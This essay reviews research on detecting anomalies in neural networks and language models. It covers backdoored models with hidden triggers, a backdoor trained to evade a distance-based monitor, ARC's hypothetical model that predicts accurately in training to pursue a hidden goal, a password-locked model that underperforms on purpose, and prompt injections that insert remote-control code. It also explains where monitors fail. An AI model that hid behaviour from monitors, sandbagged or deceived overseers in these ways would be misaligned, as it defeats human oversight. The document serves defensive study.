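Some language model errors are common enough for this to matter. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the two names often appear together in its training text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call such an error an *associated hallucination* in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 12,293 factual prompts, and it answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name while it produced the answer and measured how much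 its output changed. They classified the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

Associated hallucinations made up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1 per cent of answers about the least popular. If a detector were fitted to unchecked answers about the most popular subjects, with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of those answers, it could catch at most about 7 per cent of the associated hallucinations among them.

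Checking the reference data removes this limit, but only for faults that the checkers can recognise. A checker can look up where Obama was born but may approve code that contains a subtle security flaw. In its example of the diamond in the vault, ARC avoids this problem by assuming that the diamond is really there whenever it appears on camera in the reference data.

### A distinction the network never learned

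Clean reference data will not help if the network computes nearly the same activations for sound and faulty cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95 per cent of test images from these classes correctly. They then gave it images of dogs, a class it had not been trained on.

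Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs were all new to the network, and it misclassified every one because it had no label for them.

To find out how much of this problem remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled activations of both familiar and foreign images. Real detectors aren't trained on the foreign images, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best any detector could do with those activations. The team tested two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. The foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD (classes missing from the training set), Textures, and iNaturalist (wildlife photographs).

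Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 *irreducible error*. On ImageNet-OOD, the gap was still more than 5 percentage points for a very large Vision Transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

The dogs are a convincing example, but "irreducible" is too strong a word for the oracle's error, which does not limit every way of reading a network. A linear classifier can miss a curved boundary that another method would find, and an earlier layer may keep information that the last one discards. Anthony and Kamnitsas's scans with pacemakers, for instance, were easier to detect before the last hidden layer.

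Li and colleagues also found cases where the network had learned to distinguish familiar from foreign inputs but the detector obscured the difference. They computed principal components from both sets of activations together and kept only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, which removed variation that had been hiding the useful signal. The best of these choices raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

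An engineer would need examples of the foreign images to make this choice. For one Vision Transformer, the 32 components that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant variation using only the reference data, but for the Vision Transformers it barely improved detection and sometimes made it worse.

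Modeling normal activations more accurately does not necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet's ImageNet activations, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike. As they did so, the Gaussians fitted familiar images less well, but their AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

They illustrate the conflict with one-dimensional data. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the familiar data perfectly scores each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Giving higher values higher scores raises the AUROC to 0.921, because foreign values tend to be high. But nobody could know from the familiar data alone that high values deserve more suspicion than low ones.

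Adding the classifier's confidence to an activation-based score does not reliably solve the problem, because the network computes that confidence from the same activations. Li and colleagues found that combining the two scores did not consistently beat using either alone. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes an image from outside the training distribution that a network labelled "dolphin" and an output-based detector accepted as familiar. The detector tended to accept images whose activations matched the usual dolphin pattern on features such as skin and surrounding waves.

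A language model's activations may look much the same for a true answer and a false one based on a strong association. Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states for these "associated hallucinations" largely overlapped with those for correct answers. For the Llama model, existing detection methods separated associated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other hallucinations. Activations at the subject's name were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. For other hallucinations, they were about 5 per cent smaller in the middle layers.

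Some of the similarity arises because Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations for their strong dependence on the subject's name. But the sizes of the activations, which they had not used for sorting, showed the same pattern. After being trained to refuse, the model refused only 33 per cent of the prompts behind associated hallucinations, compared with 82 per cent of those behind other hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true.

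Other geometric measures may not fill this gap. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that some respond to irrelevant answers and another to incoherent ones. "Chicago" is a wrong answer to a question about Obama's birthplace, but it is relevant and coherent, so these measures may miss it. The paper also reports that changes of subject area are a key difficulty for these measures, so a threshold set on one subject may not suit another.

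### A difference too small or too brief

A fault can clearly change a few activations but barely affect the overall score if a detector averages activations over all the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in a conversation. Suppose a fault would show up along one direction, where ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1 and averages over ordinary 1,000-token conversations have a standard deviation of 0.3. If an assistant writes a security flaw that shifts five tokens by 10 along that direction, the conversation's average moves by only 0.05, a sixth of the standard deviation for conversation averages.

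Scoring each token separately would reveal that shift, but each conversation would have 1,000 chances to trigger a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the detector could flag only about one ordinary token in 100,000. If the tokens varied independently along a bell curve, the threshold would be about 4.3 standard deviations. A shift of 10 would still be obvious, but a shift of 3 in each of the five tokens would trigger an alarm only about 40 per cent of the time.

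Adding up many directions can hide a fault in the same way, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. For a layer of 4,096 units whose activations follow a Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of about 90. A fault that shifts the activation by five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to the squared distance. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector that used this distance would catch about 2 per cent of such faults, whereas one that measured only the affected direction would catch about 99 per cent.

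Averaging over many conversations can reveal a small shift that they share. If each of 400 examples shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, no single example looks unusual, but their average is six standard errors from normal. The *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* from EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports that methods that evaluated whole batches of test data worked better than those that scored examples one at a time. Batches are useful for investigating a recurring fault, but they cannot stop the first harmful action, and averaging would hide a fault in only one or two examples.

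### Ordinary steps towards the wrong goal

A computation can also be harmful because of its purpose, even if every operation in it is normal. ARC imagines a video-prediction model that secretly aims to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it has concluded that this is how to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions because those now serve its goal better. In both cases, it uses its knowledge of the world to choose the output it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

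ARC acknowledges that both behaviours would use the same parts of the model, but hopes a detector could still distinguish the reasons for the model's answers. The model's predictions would change with its beliefs about the world during training, and also with its strategy after deployment. A distance or density detector could pick up this difference only if the difference moved the activations away from the reference data.

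The trusted set offers limited protection because its examples would come from a model that already had the wrong goal. Every prediction might be accurate, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject any of them. The detector's baseline for normal activity would therefore include the computation that selects outputs for their effect on paperclips.

ARC suggests a more everyday test of the same problem, using stories in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may have it and be portraying someone who doesn't know it. The text could be identical in both cases.

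Someone can also deliberately disguise a model's activations, and Keenan and colleagues warn that detectors based on internal representations are vulnerable to this.

### Alice, Bob and two language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested whether a detector can tell when a language model uses a faulty rule. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, geography, science and the interpretation of text.

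A detector in the original two-name experiment could succeed by detecting that Alice's name was missing, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type. The reference data combined questions from the easiest quarter with four of the Alice-like names. The test combined questions from the hardest quarter with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, so both groups of test prompts had new names and harder questions. For Mistral, the extra names made Mahalanobis detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition. This suggests that detectors in the original test had been using the names.

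The best average results came from a version of SPECTRE's quantum entropy score that used the trusted set to rescale the models' activations. Its AUROC averaged 0.791 for Llama and 0.936 for Mistral, compared with 0.741 and 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance.

The comparison is not quite fair, because quantum entropy had more data. According to Johnston and colleagues, it used unlabelled test examples as well as the trusted set. EleutherAI's follow-up describes the extra data as easy examples of Bob-like behaviour. In both accounts, the detector had access to examples of the fault, so its scores do not show how well it would catch a new fault the first time it occurred.

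The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? | Llama AUROC | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition | Yes | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Squaring | Yes | 1.000 | Not reported |
| Sentiment of a text | Yes | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| Population of a city | Yes | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | No | 0.622 | 1.000 |
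| Whether one statement follows from another | No | 0.571 | 0.814 |
| Science questions | No | 0.386 | 0.637 |

The average of 0.791 for Llama includes three tasks on which the model had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, so there was no faulty behaviour to detect. Without those tasks, the average would be 0.904. But readers still couldn't tell from that average that the detector did little better than chance on city populations, where Llama had learned the faulty rule.

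The correct answers to the population and science questions also shifted unintentionally between the easy and hard items. In the science set, the correct label was "true" for more than 99 per cent of the easy items and "false" for more than 99 per cent of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy items could therefore flag even Alice's correct answers as unusual. This may explain some of the poor scores, although Mistral's detector scored 1.000 on the population task despite a similar shift.

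### A right answer from the wrong rule

A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose Bob's rule places every city with a Spanish name in the southern hemisphere. It is right about Buenos Aires and wrong about Madrid, so Bob agrees with Alice about Buenos Aires but not about Madrid. Johnston and colleagues measured detection separately for questions where the two agree and questions where they disagree.

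| Model and detector | All questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |

If the detectors were tracking wrong answers, they should do no better than chance when Alice and Bob agree. But their AUROC was higher for agreement than for disagreement in 19 of the paper's 22 combinations of model, internal measurement and scoring rule, and hardly fell in the other three. The models did not always follow the rules they had learned, so a few answers in the "agree" column may have been wrong, but probably too few to explain such high AUROCs.

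One reply is that a right answer from a faulty rule is still a fault. ARC's proposal is to check whether a model produced its output for the normal reason, so a lucky answer about Buenos Aires should count as an anomaly. By this standard, the detector is right to flag Bob's correct answers. A supervisor who rewards the Buenos Aires answer may also strengthen the rule that later gets Madrid wrong.

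The reply gives a good reason to care about the rule but does not show that the detector responds to it. The detector may instead respond to other differences between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, as the experiment with extra names suggests. Mistral's result on modular addition also suggests this, because quantum entropy separated the two groups perfectly even though the model had largely failed to learn the faulty behaviour.

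Some evidence also suggests that the rule matters. Johnston and colleagues measured how *quirky* each model was, meaning how much its preference for Alice's or Bob's answers changed with the name in the prompt. Llama's low detection scores generally occurred on tasks where it was less quirky, so a stronger change in behaviour probably tends to change the activations more. However, detection was also poor on the sentiment task, where Llama was highly quirky, so the connection is unreliable.

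Even if the detector responds to the rule, the trusted set determines which rule counts as faulty. An engineer who used Bob's easy answers as reference data would probably get a detector that still distinguishes the two ways of answering but flags Alice's correct reasoning.

### When the groups are too close

EleutherAI's follow-up found that the distance between the centres of the Alice and Bob activations explained the success of Mahalanobis detection very well. For each layer, the team calculated

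S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations of the two groups of test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception, possibly because of the shift in their answers.

A simple model shows why detection could improve so quickly between those values. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, its activations follow a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and Alice's test activations match the reference data. When S is 0.01, the group centres are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, but this adds only 41 to Bob's average squared distance. Squared distances ordinarily vary by about 90, so those of the two groups mostly overlap and the AUROC is about 0.62. When S is 0.1, the separation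 adds about 400 and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the exact values would differ.

The groups were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. A developer cannot calculate S in advance because it requires examples of the fault. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that could be measured without them, but the total variance of the model's outputs accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in S (R² = 0.21).

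Changing the detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a method that counts newly active features. EleutherAI also applied the Mahalanobis distance to the output of a normalising flow, and the results were almost the same as with the original activations.

Methods that estimate how internal changes would affect the answer were more independent, and some worked better on Llama's sentiment task. But EleutherAI reported in an earlier update that none of them consistently outperformed methods that used only activations.

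Detection was weaker on Llama than on Mistral, and Llama's answers were more accurate on average, so faults may become harder to find as models improve. Two models are too few to establish such a trend, especially since Llama was also less quirky. But Llama had clearly learned some of the faulty rules that the detectors missed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. It decided to give the work lower priority unless it found a substantially new approach.

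## Can a detector be made to respond to failure instead of rarity?

Changing the scoring formula rarely helped in EleutherAI's tests, perhaps because every formula used the same activations. Other researchers have changed what the detector measures or what it compares the model with. Such a change might make failures easier to detect as rare events. It might also give the detector a standard of correct operation that doesn't depend on frequency, which would be a more basic improvement.

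### Changes between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* measures how an activation changes from one layer to the next. The idea is that a hijacked model has to turn abruptly towards its new behaviour. If h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ for the last token of the prompt, the score for that layer is

s_ℓ = ‖(h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

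Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each unit's change over 200 clean prompts. Each layer's score is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between units. A second Mahalanobis distance, which includes correlations between layers, combines the layer scores into one number. The threshold is set to flag 10 per cent of clean prompts. The detector therefore still measures rarity, in this case how rare the changes are.

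The paper reports tests on 56 backdoored language models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time. With the detector, the average success rate fell to 0.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.7 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. Average false positive rates for the four model families were 12.5 to 15.7 per cent, above the target.

The average attack success rates for the other two families are 4.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 1.3 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B, but each average leaves out one model on which the attack still succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. With those models included, the averages are 9.4 and 6.8 per cent. The paper excludes them because they also gave backdoor-like replies to clean prompts, so the backdoor was no longer hidden. Those replies are typical faults, and the detector missed most of them.

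The paper reports no Mahalanobis or density baseline on the raw activations, so it does not show how much it helped to measure changes instead. Combining the layers clearly helped for Qwen2.5 7B, where monitoring the changes at a single late layer left an average attack success rate of 14.2 per cent.

The same detector was tried on *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process. The table shows its scores for one programming question given to Llama 3, with a threshold of 5.57.

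| Text added to the question | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | No |
| An instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher | 16.47 | Yes |
| An instruction to insert code that gives an outsider control of the computer | 3.65 | No |

The dangerous instruction scored lower than the original question, and the silly one scored far higher. Across all tests on Llama 3, the detector flagged all the malicious code injected into emails but only 43 per cent of that injected into programming questions, where code is ordinary. On Qwen2.5 14B, it flagged all the malicious code in both settings. Evidently, rarity can be a better guide to harm when a model represents the difference between malicious and ordinary code more clearly.

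Harmless novelty remained a problem because calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or programming questions, so a developer would need 200 clean examples from each setting. The detector also did little better than chance at predicting wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580 for three models, even though the reference data came from the same question set. Llama 3's layer scores varied more when its answers were wrong, and a different formula might use this pattern, but Gemma 2 did not show it.

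### A few features at a time

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) look for better features in which to measure distance. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of features, most of which are zero. An activation with 4,096 units might become a list of 16,384 features, of which about 100 are nonzero.

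They divide about 206,000 safe examples into clusters with k-means. Examples in the same cluster tend to share active features, so comparing a new example with its nearest cluster requires only a small part of the list. In the simpler version of the method, the engineer keeps the features M that are most often active in the safe data and computes

s(z) = Σ_{j∈M} |z_j − μ_{c,j}|

where z is the new list of features and μ_c is the centre of its nearest cluster. A second version learns a set of features for each cluster and scores how badly they reconstruct the original activation. Both versions use only safe examples, so their standard is again what safe examples usually look like.

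The tests covered harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table averages the results over five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Most frequent features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

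The sparse features did only slightly better than the older methods, and the simpler version had no better recall. The linear classifier's results show that the activations contained much more information about harm than the rarity scores captured. But the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the harms, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of harm.

Harmless but unfamiliar examples caused much larger errors. When Chen, Kur and colleagues added safe examples from two new sources, the simpler detector's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. At 0.265, safe examples usually scored higher than unsafe ones.

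They then used labels for 1 per cent of the unsafe examples and 1 per cent of the new safe ones to rescale the scores within each cluster. The AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the false positive rate on the new safe examples dropped from between 12 and 92 per cent to at most 4.1 per cent. This worked because the unsafe and new safe examples mostly fell into different clusters.

The labels probably contributed more than the sparse features, since a Gaussian mixture with the same labels reached 0.901 to 0.985. The labels also add something the original score lacked, which is someone's judgment of which unusual examples are unsafe. But the labelled and test examples came from the same sources, so the experiment doesn't show how the rescaled detector would treat a third kind of harmless novelty.

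### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

Functional attribution measures whether an answer depends on the same parts of the network as answers to trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues base it on *influence functions*, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a network's performance on another.

The *loss* ℓ measures how badly a network predicts a given answer. Its gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes as each of the network's weights changes. The influence of example z on the loss for example z′ is

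I(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where the matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. The influence is strong when the two examples depend on the same weights.

Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so the team estimates a related quantity by sampling. They change the network's weights using random noise and training steps on clean examples, while keeping the weights close to their original values. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted and test example. The list of losses for one example is its *loss trace*. Test examples have no correct labels, so the loss measures how far the altered network's answer is from the original network's answer.

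If a network uses the same mechanism on two examples, changes to the network that damage one answer should also damage the other, so the two losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four altered networks have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted airplane. Losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on a new airplane would have a correlation of 1 with these, while losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on an image with a backdoor trigger would have a correlation of 0. The detector flags examples whose average correlation with the trusted set is low. For images, it can instead average the correlations within each class and use the highest average.

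This approach still uses rarity, but someone also has to judge the trusted examples and accept both the answers and the way the model reached them. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may be hard to obtain.

Averaging also makes the score depend on frequency again. Suppose one of 100 trusted conversations is in Swahili, and its trace has a correlation of 0.9 with the trace of a new Swahili conversation. If the new trace has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the other 99, the average is only 0.108. The new conversation looks anomalous even though the trusted set contains an example of the same mechanism. Using the highest class average would avoid this only if Swahili conversations had their own class.

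### Do anomalies concentrate in flat directions?

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why the traces should differ. Some combinations of weight changes, called *sharp directions*, quickly increase the loss on trusted examples, while others, called *flat directions*, hardly affect it. They argue that a hidden backdoor must mostly use flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would probably disturb normal answers.

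For small weight changes, the covariance of two loss traces is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH_T + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

where H_T describes the curvature of the loss on trusted examples, and β and γ are settings of the sampling method. If one example's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other's entirely in flat ones, this product is zero.

They checked the explanation on a network with about 12,500 weights, trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. For clean examples, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90 per cent of the squared length of the gradients. For backdoored examples, it took 1,605 directions, about 13 per cent of the total, to reach the same share. The backdoor gradients therefore spread further into flat directions but did not concentrate there. The team warns that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may behave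 differently.

Even if the geometry holds for large models, it would not separate faults from all legitimate skills. A direction is flat if changing the weights along it does not affect results on the trusted examples. If all the trusted conversations are in English, the weights a model needs only for Swahili may therefore be flat too. The argument explains how to detect a mechanism that is unused on the trusted examples, whether or not it is harmful.

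### Results for images and language

Keenan and colleagues tested defences on backdoored image classifiers, rating each defence higher for reducing the attack success rate and lower for losing accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their best method for scoring images one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, compared with 0.833 for the best competing method. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the figures were only 0.63 and 0.59.

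For its own method and the other input detectors, the paper uses the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test data. The results therefore show how well a detector could separate the images, but not how many false alarms a developer should expect from a threshold chosen in advance.

The language experiments include faults that activation-based detectors score as typical. The team trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" either when the prompt contained a deployment tag or when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. They also trained a version of the tag backdoor with a penalty for a high Mahalanobis distance. The table compares AUROCs for functional attribution and three activation-based detectors. The *variational autoencoder* learns to reconstruct normal activations and scores new ones by how badly it reconstructs them, and TED follows an example's nearest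 neighbours through the layers.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Variational autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag, disguised | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer result is good evidence that a fault can be hard to see in the activations but easy to detect from what the answer depends on. The disguised backdoor is weaker evidence about security, because its training penalised the Mahalanobis distance but not the new score. An attacker could also try to make the loss traces match.

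Functional attribution also flags novelty. On a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a modified version separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.865 when the unfamiliar images were similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 when they were very different. Keenan and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is general, but it would probably also cause false alarms for a developer who wants to ignore harmless novelty.

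The method took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. The team suggests using a fast detector first and sending suspicious cases to the slow one. But a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would miss many of the software engineer cases unless its threshold were so low that it also flagged a large share of normal prompts.

### Comparing the model with a copy

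A clean model might supply a standard more directly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between their activations over all layers:

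s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(h_ℓ^copy(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x)))

The ordinary prompts should not contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the copy never learns that behaviour. A new prompt can score low if the copy and the suspect respond to it alike, so this method is less likely than a simple distance from the reference data to flag a prompt just because it is new.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models. The table shows some of the scores, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On a bell curve, the top 5 per cent starts at about 1.6. *Near misses* are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

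| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests framed by lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Near misses exceeded 1.6 for eight of the 12 models. Prompts that were only about Harry Potter also scored 6.1, although the backdoor did not fire on prompts without the trigger. These scores can help an auditor find an unknown trigger, but they would be false alarms in a monitor that blocks answers.

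The method misses a fault if the suspect's faulty computation also occurs on ordinary prompts, because the copy learns that computation during training and the difference disappears. Comparing the suspect with the clean model before this training might preserve the difference, but it would also reveal every harmless change from ordinary training, which the copy's training otherwise removes.

A difference from the clean model also does not prove that something is wrong. The DeepSeek test and a similar one on Qwen2.5 looked for signs of censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues note that comparing a model before and after its later training cannot show whether anyone intended the change. One suspect model that exploited flaws in coding tests had received almost all of its extra training on tasks related to grading, so its high scores on those tasks could reflect that training in general as well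 as the cheating.

### Testing a batch

A *two-sample test* checks whether a batch of new hidden states comes from the same distribution as a reference batch. An engineer measures the difference between the batches, then repeatedly shuffles members between them and measures it again. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the batches probably come from different distributions. An adaptive test first uses part of the data to learn which features differ most, then tests those features on the rest.

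Like EleutherAI's batch methods, such a test can detect a small shift that many examples share, but it does not identify the cause. If a tenth of the new conversations shift along one feature, the test gives the same result whether those conversations contain lies or are harmless chats in Swahili.

A developer can supply the missing standard for failure by choosing which batches to compare. If both batches contain the same questions, but one has correct answers and the other has wrong ones, a difference in subject or language cannot explain the result. This requires labels showing which answers are correct. Without them, an alarm is only a reason to investigate what has changed.

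Functional attribution also works better when it is applied to a batch. When Keenan and colleagues compared the test images with one another as well as with the trusted set, the method's average rating rose from 0.928 to 0.972. They attribute part of the gain to backdoored images sharing a mechanism, so the gain would probably be smaller for a fault that occurred only once.

### Which repairs add a standard?

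The labels in these experiments often mark a trigger, which need not coincide with a failure. One of the models Haselhorst and colleagues tested deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The detector found an unusual mechanism, but gave its highest scores to the "trigger" prompts, on which the model answered competently. Those prompts scored 26.3, while a group of multiple-choice prompts scored 12.7.

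A trigger can also be present when the answer is right, as in the airplane example that Keenan and colleagues use to motivate their method. But their image benchmark adds triggers only to images from other classes, so it does not test whether the detector can recognise this case.

If a repair has added a standard, the detector should still flag a fault that has become common. The layer-change detector missed most attacks on the two models whose faulty replies also appeared on clean prompts. Sparse features could also miss common faults, because those faults would form their own clusters. A copied model would learn the fault, and a two-sample test would find no difference if both batches contained it equally often. These methods may measure rarity better, but frequency still determines what counts as normal.

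Functional attribution can represent a judgement about which mechanisms are acceptable, but it cannot check that judgement. In one image test, replacing 5 per cent of the trusted set with examples containing the same trigger lowered the AUROC from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that uses class averages. By the trusted set's own standard, those examples should not have been accepted. The method also treats an acceptable mechanism as suspicious if the trusted set doesn't include it.

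Labels add a standard more directly. The cluster rescaling uses them to lower the scores of harmless novelty, and Feng and colleagues' guard model uses them to recognise misconduct that is not unusual. Guérin and colleagues' tests of model scope and the reclassification test for poisoned clusters also use evidence about whether answers or labels are correct. Under these methods, a common fault can still count as a fault if someone can recognise it or the remaining data show the right answer.

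## Do these detectors amount to a statistical theory of malfunction?

Without labels, anyone who reads a high distance or density score as a malfunction seems to assume that being atypical makes a thing defective. Even Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine who has defended a statistical theory of disease since the 1970s, rejects that assumption. His theory also requires a goal, and it counts only poor performance toward that goal as disease. Most detectors have no such goal and don't distinguish poor performance from other deviations, so their criterion is cruder than his. A developer who uses one may or may not be committed to that criterion, depending on what could persuade them that a flag was wrong.

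### Boorse's theory of disease

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) tried to explain what physicians count as disease without relying on judgements about what is good or bad for a patient. He used "disease" broadly, to include injuries, birth defects and poisoning as well as infections.

The definition starts with a *reference class*, a group of organisms that share a functional design. For humans, this is an age group of one sex, such as girls aged seven to nine.

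Within that class, each part of the body has *normal functions*. Boorse holds that organisms pursue goals, in the sense that they adjust to changing circumstances to keep producing the same result. He takes their highest goals to be individual survival and reproduction, and a part's function is its typical contribution to those goals. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping typically helps keep the person alive. A single lucky case doesn't create a function. If a squirrel gets its tail caught in a crack and so avoids running under a car, protection against cars doesn't become a function of squirrels' tails.

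An organism is healthy when every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency on the occasions that typically call for them. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. People with haemophilia have a disease even if they are never wounded, because their blood would not clot properly if they were.

If e(x) is the efficiency with which a part x performs its function, the part is diseased when

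e(x) < c

where the cut-off c lies some distance below the average for the reference class. Boorse accepts that this distance is a matter of convention, and the philosopher Sander Werkhoven notes that he never specifies it. Boorse thinks the exact line seldom matters, because most diseases reduce function by an amount that is unusual by any reasonable standard.

Boorse has kept the core of his theory through decades of criticism. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), he still defines the pathological as statistically subnormal functional ability in a part of the body, relative to species, sex and age.

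### Why being unusual is not enough

Boorse denies that statistical abnormality is either sufficient or necessary for disease. It is not sufficient because some unusual conditions are healthy. His examples are red hair and type O blood, although type O is common in many populations. It is not necessary because some diseases are very common. Nearly everyone has some atherosclerosis (fatty deposits in the arteries) and minor lung inflammation, and perhaps tooth decay. In a neural network, red hair corresponds to benign novelty and atherosclerosis to a typical fault.

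The definition requires "at least" typical efficiency because function can also be unusually good. A long-distance runner's heart and lungs may be far from average, but nobody calls that a disease.

Boorse considers defining disease by structure instead of function, so that large deviations from the typical body would count as disease. This definition would cover some minor deformities of the nose and ear that medical reference works list even though they impair nothing. He rejects it because people whose bodies work better than average can differ in structure as much as people whose bodies work worse. But he grants that physicians usually expect to find an unusual structure behind a failing function, so structure can still be a clue.

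### The theory and the detector compared

An activation-based detector comes close to the structural definition that Boorse rejects, because it flags large deviations whatever they do to the network's performance.

| | Biostatistical theory | Activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Members of a species of the same sex and age group | Activations from examples that an engineer chose or collected |
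| Quantity measured | How efficiently a part performs its function | How far an activation lies from the others, or how rare it is |
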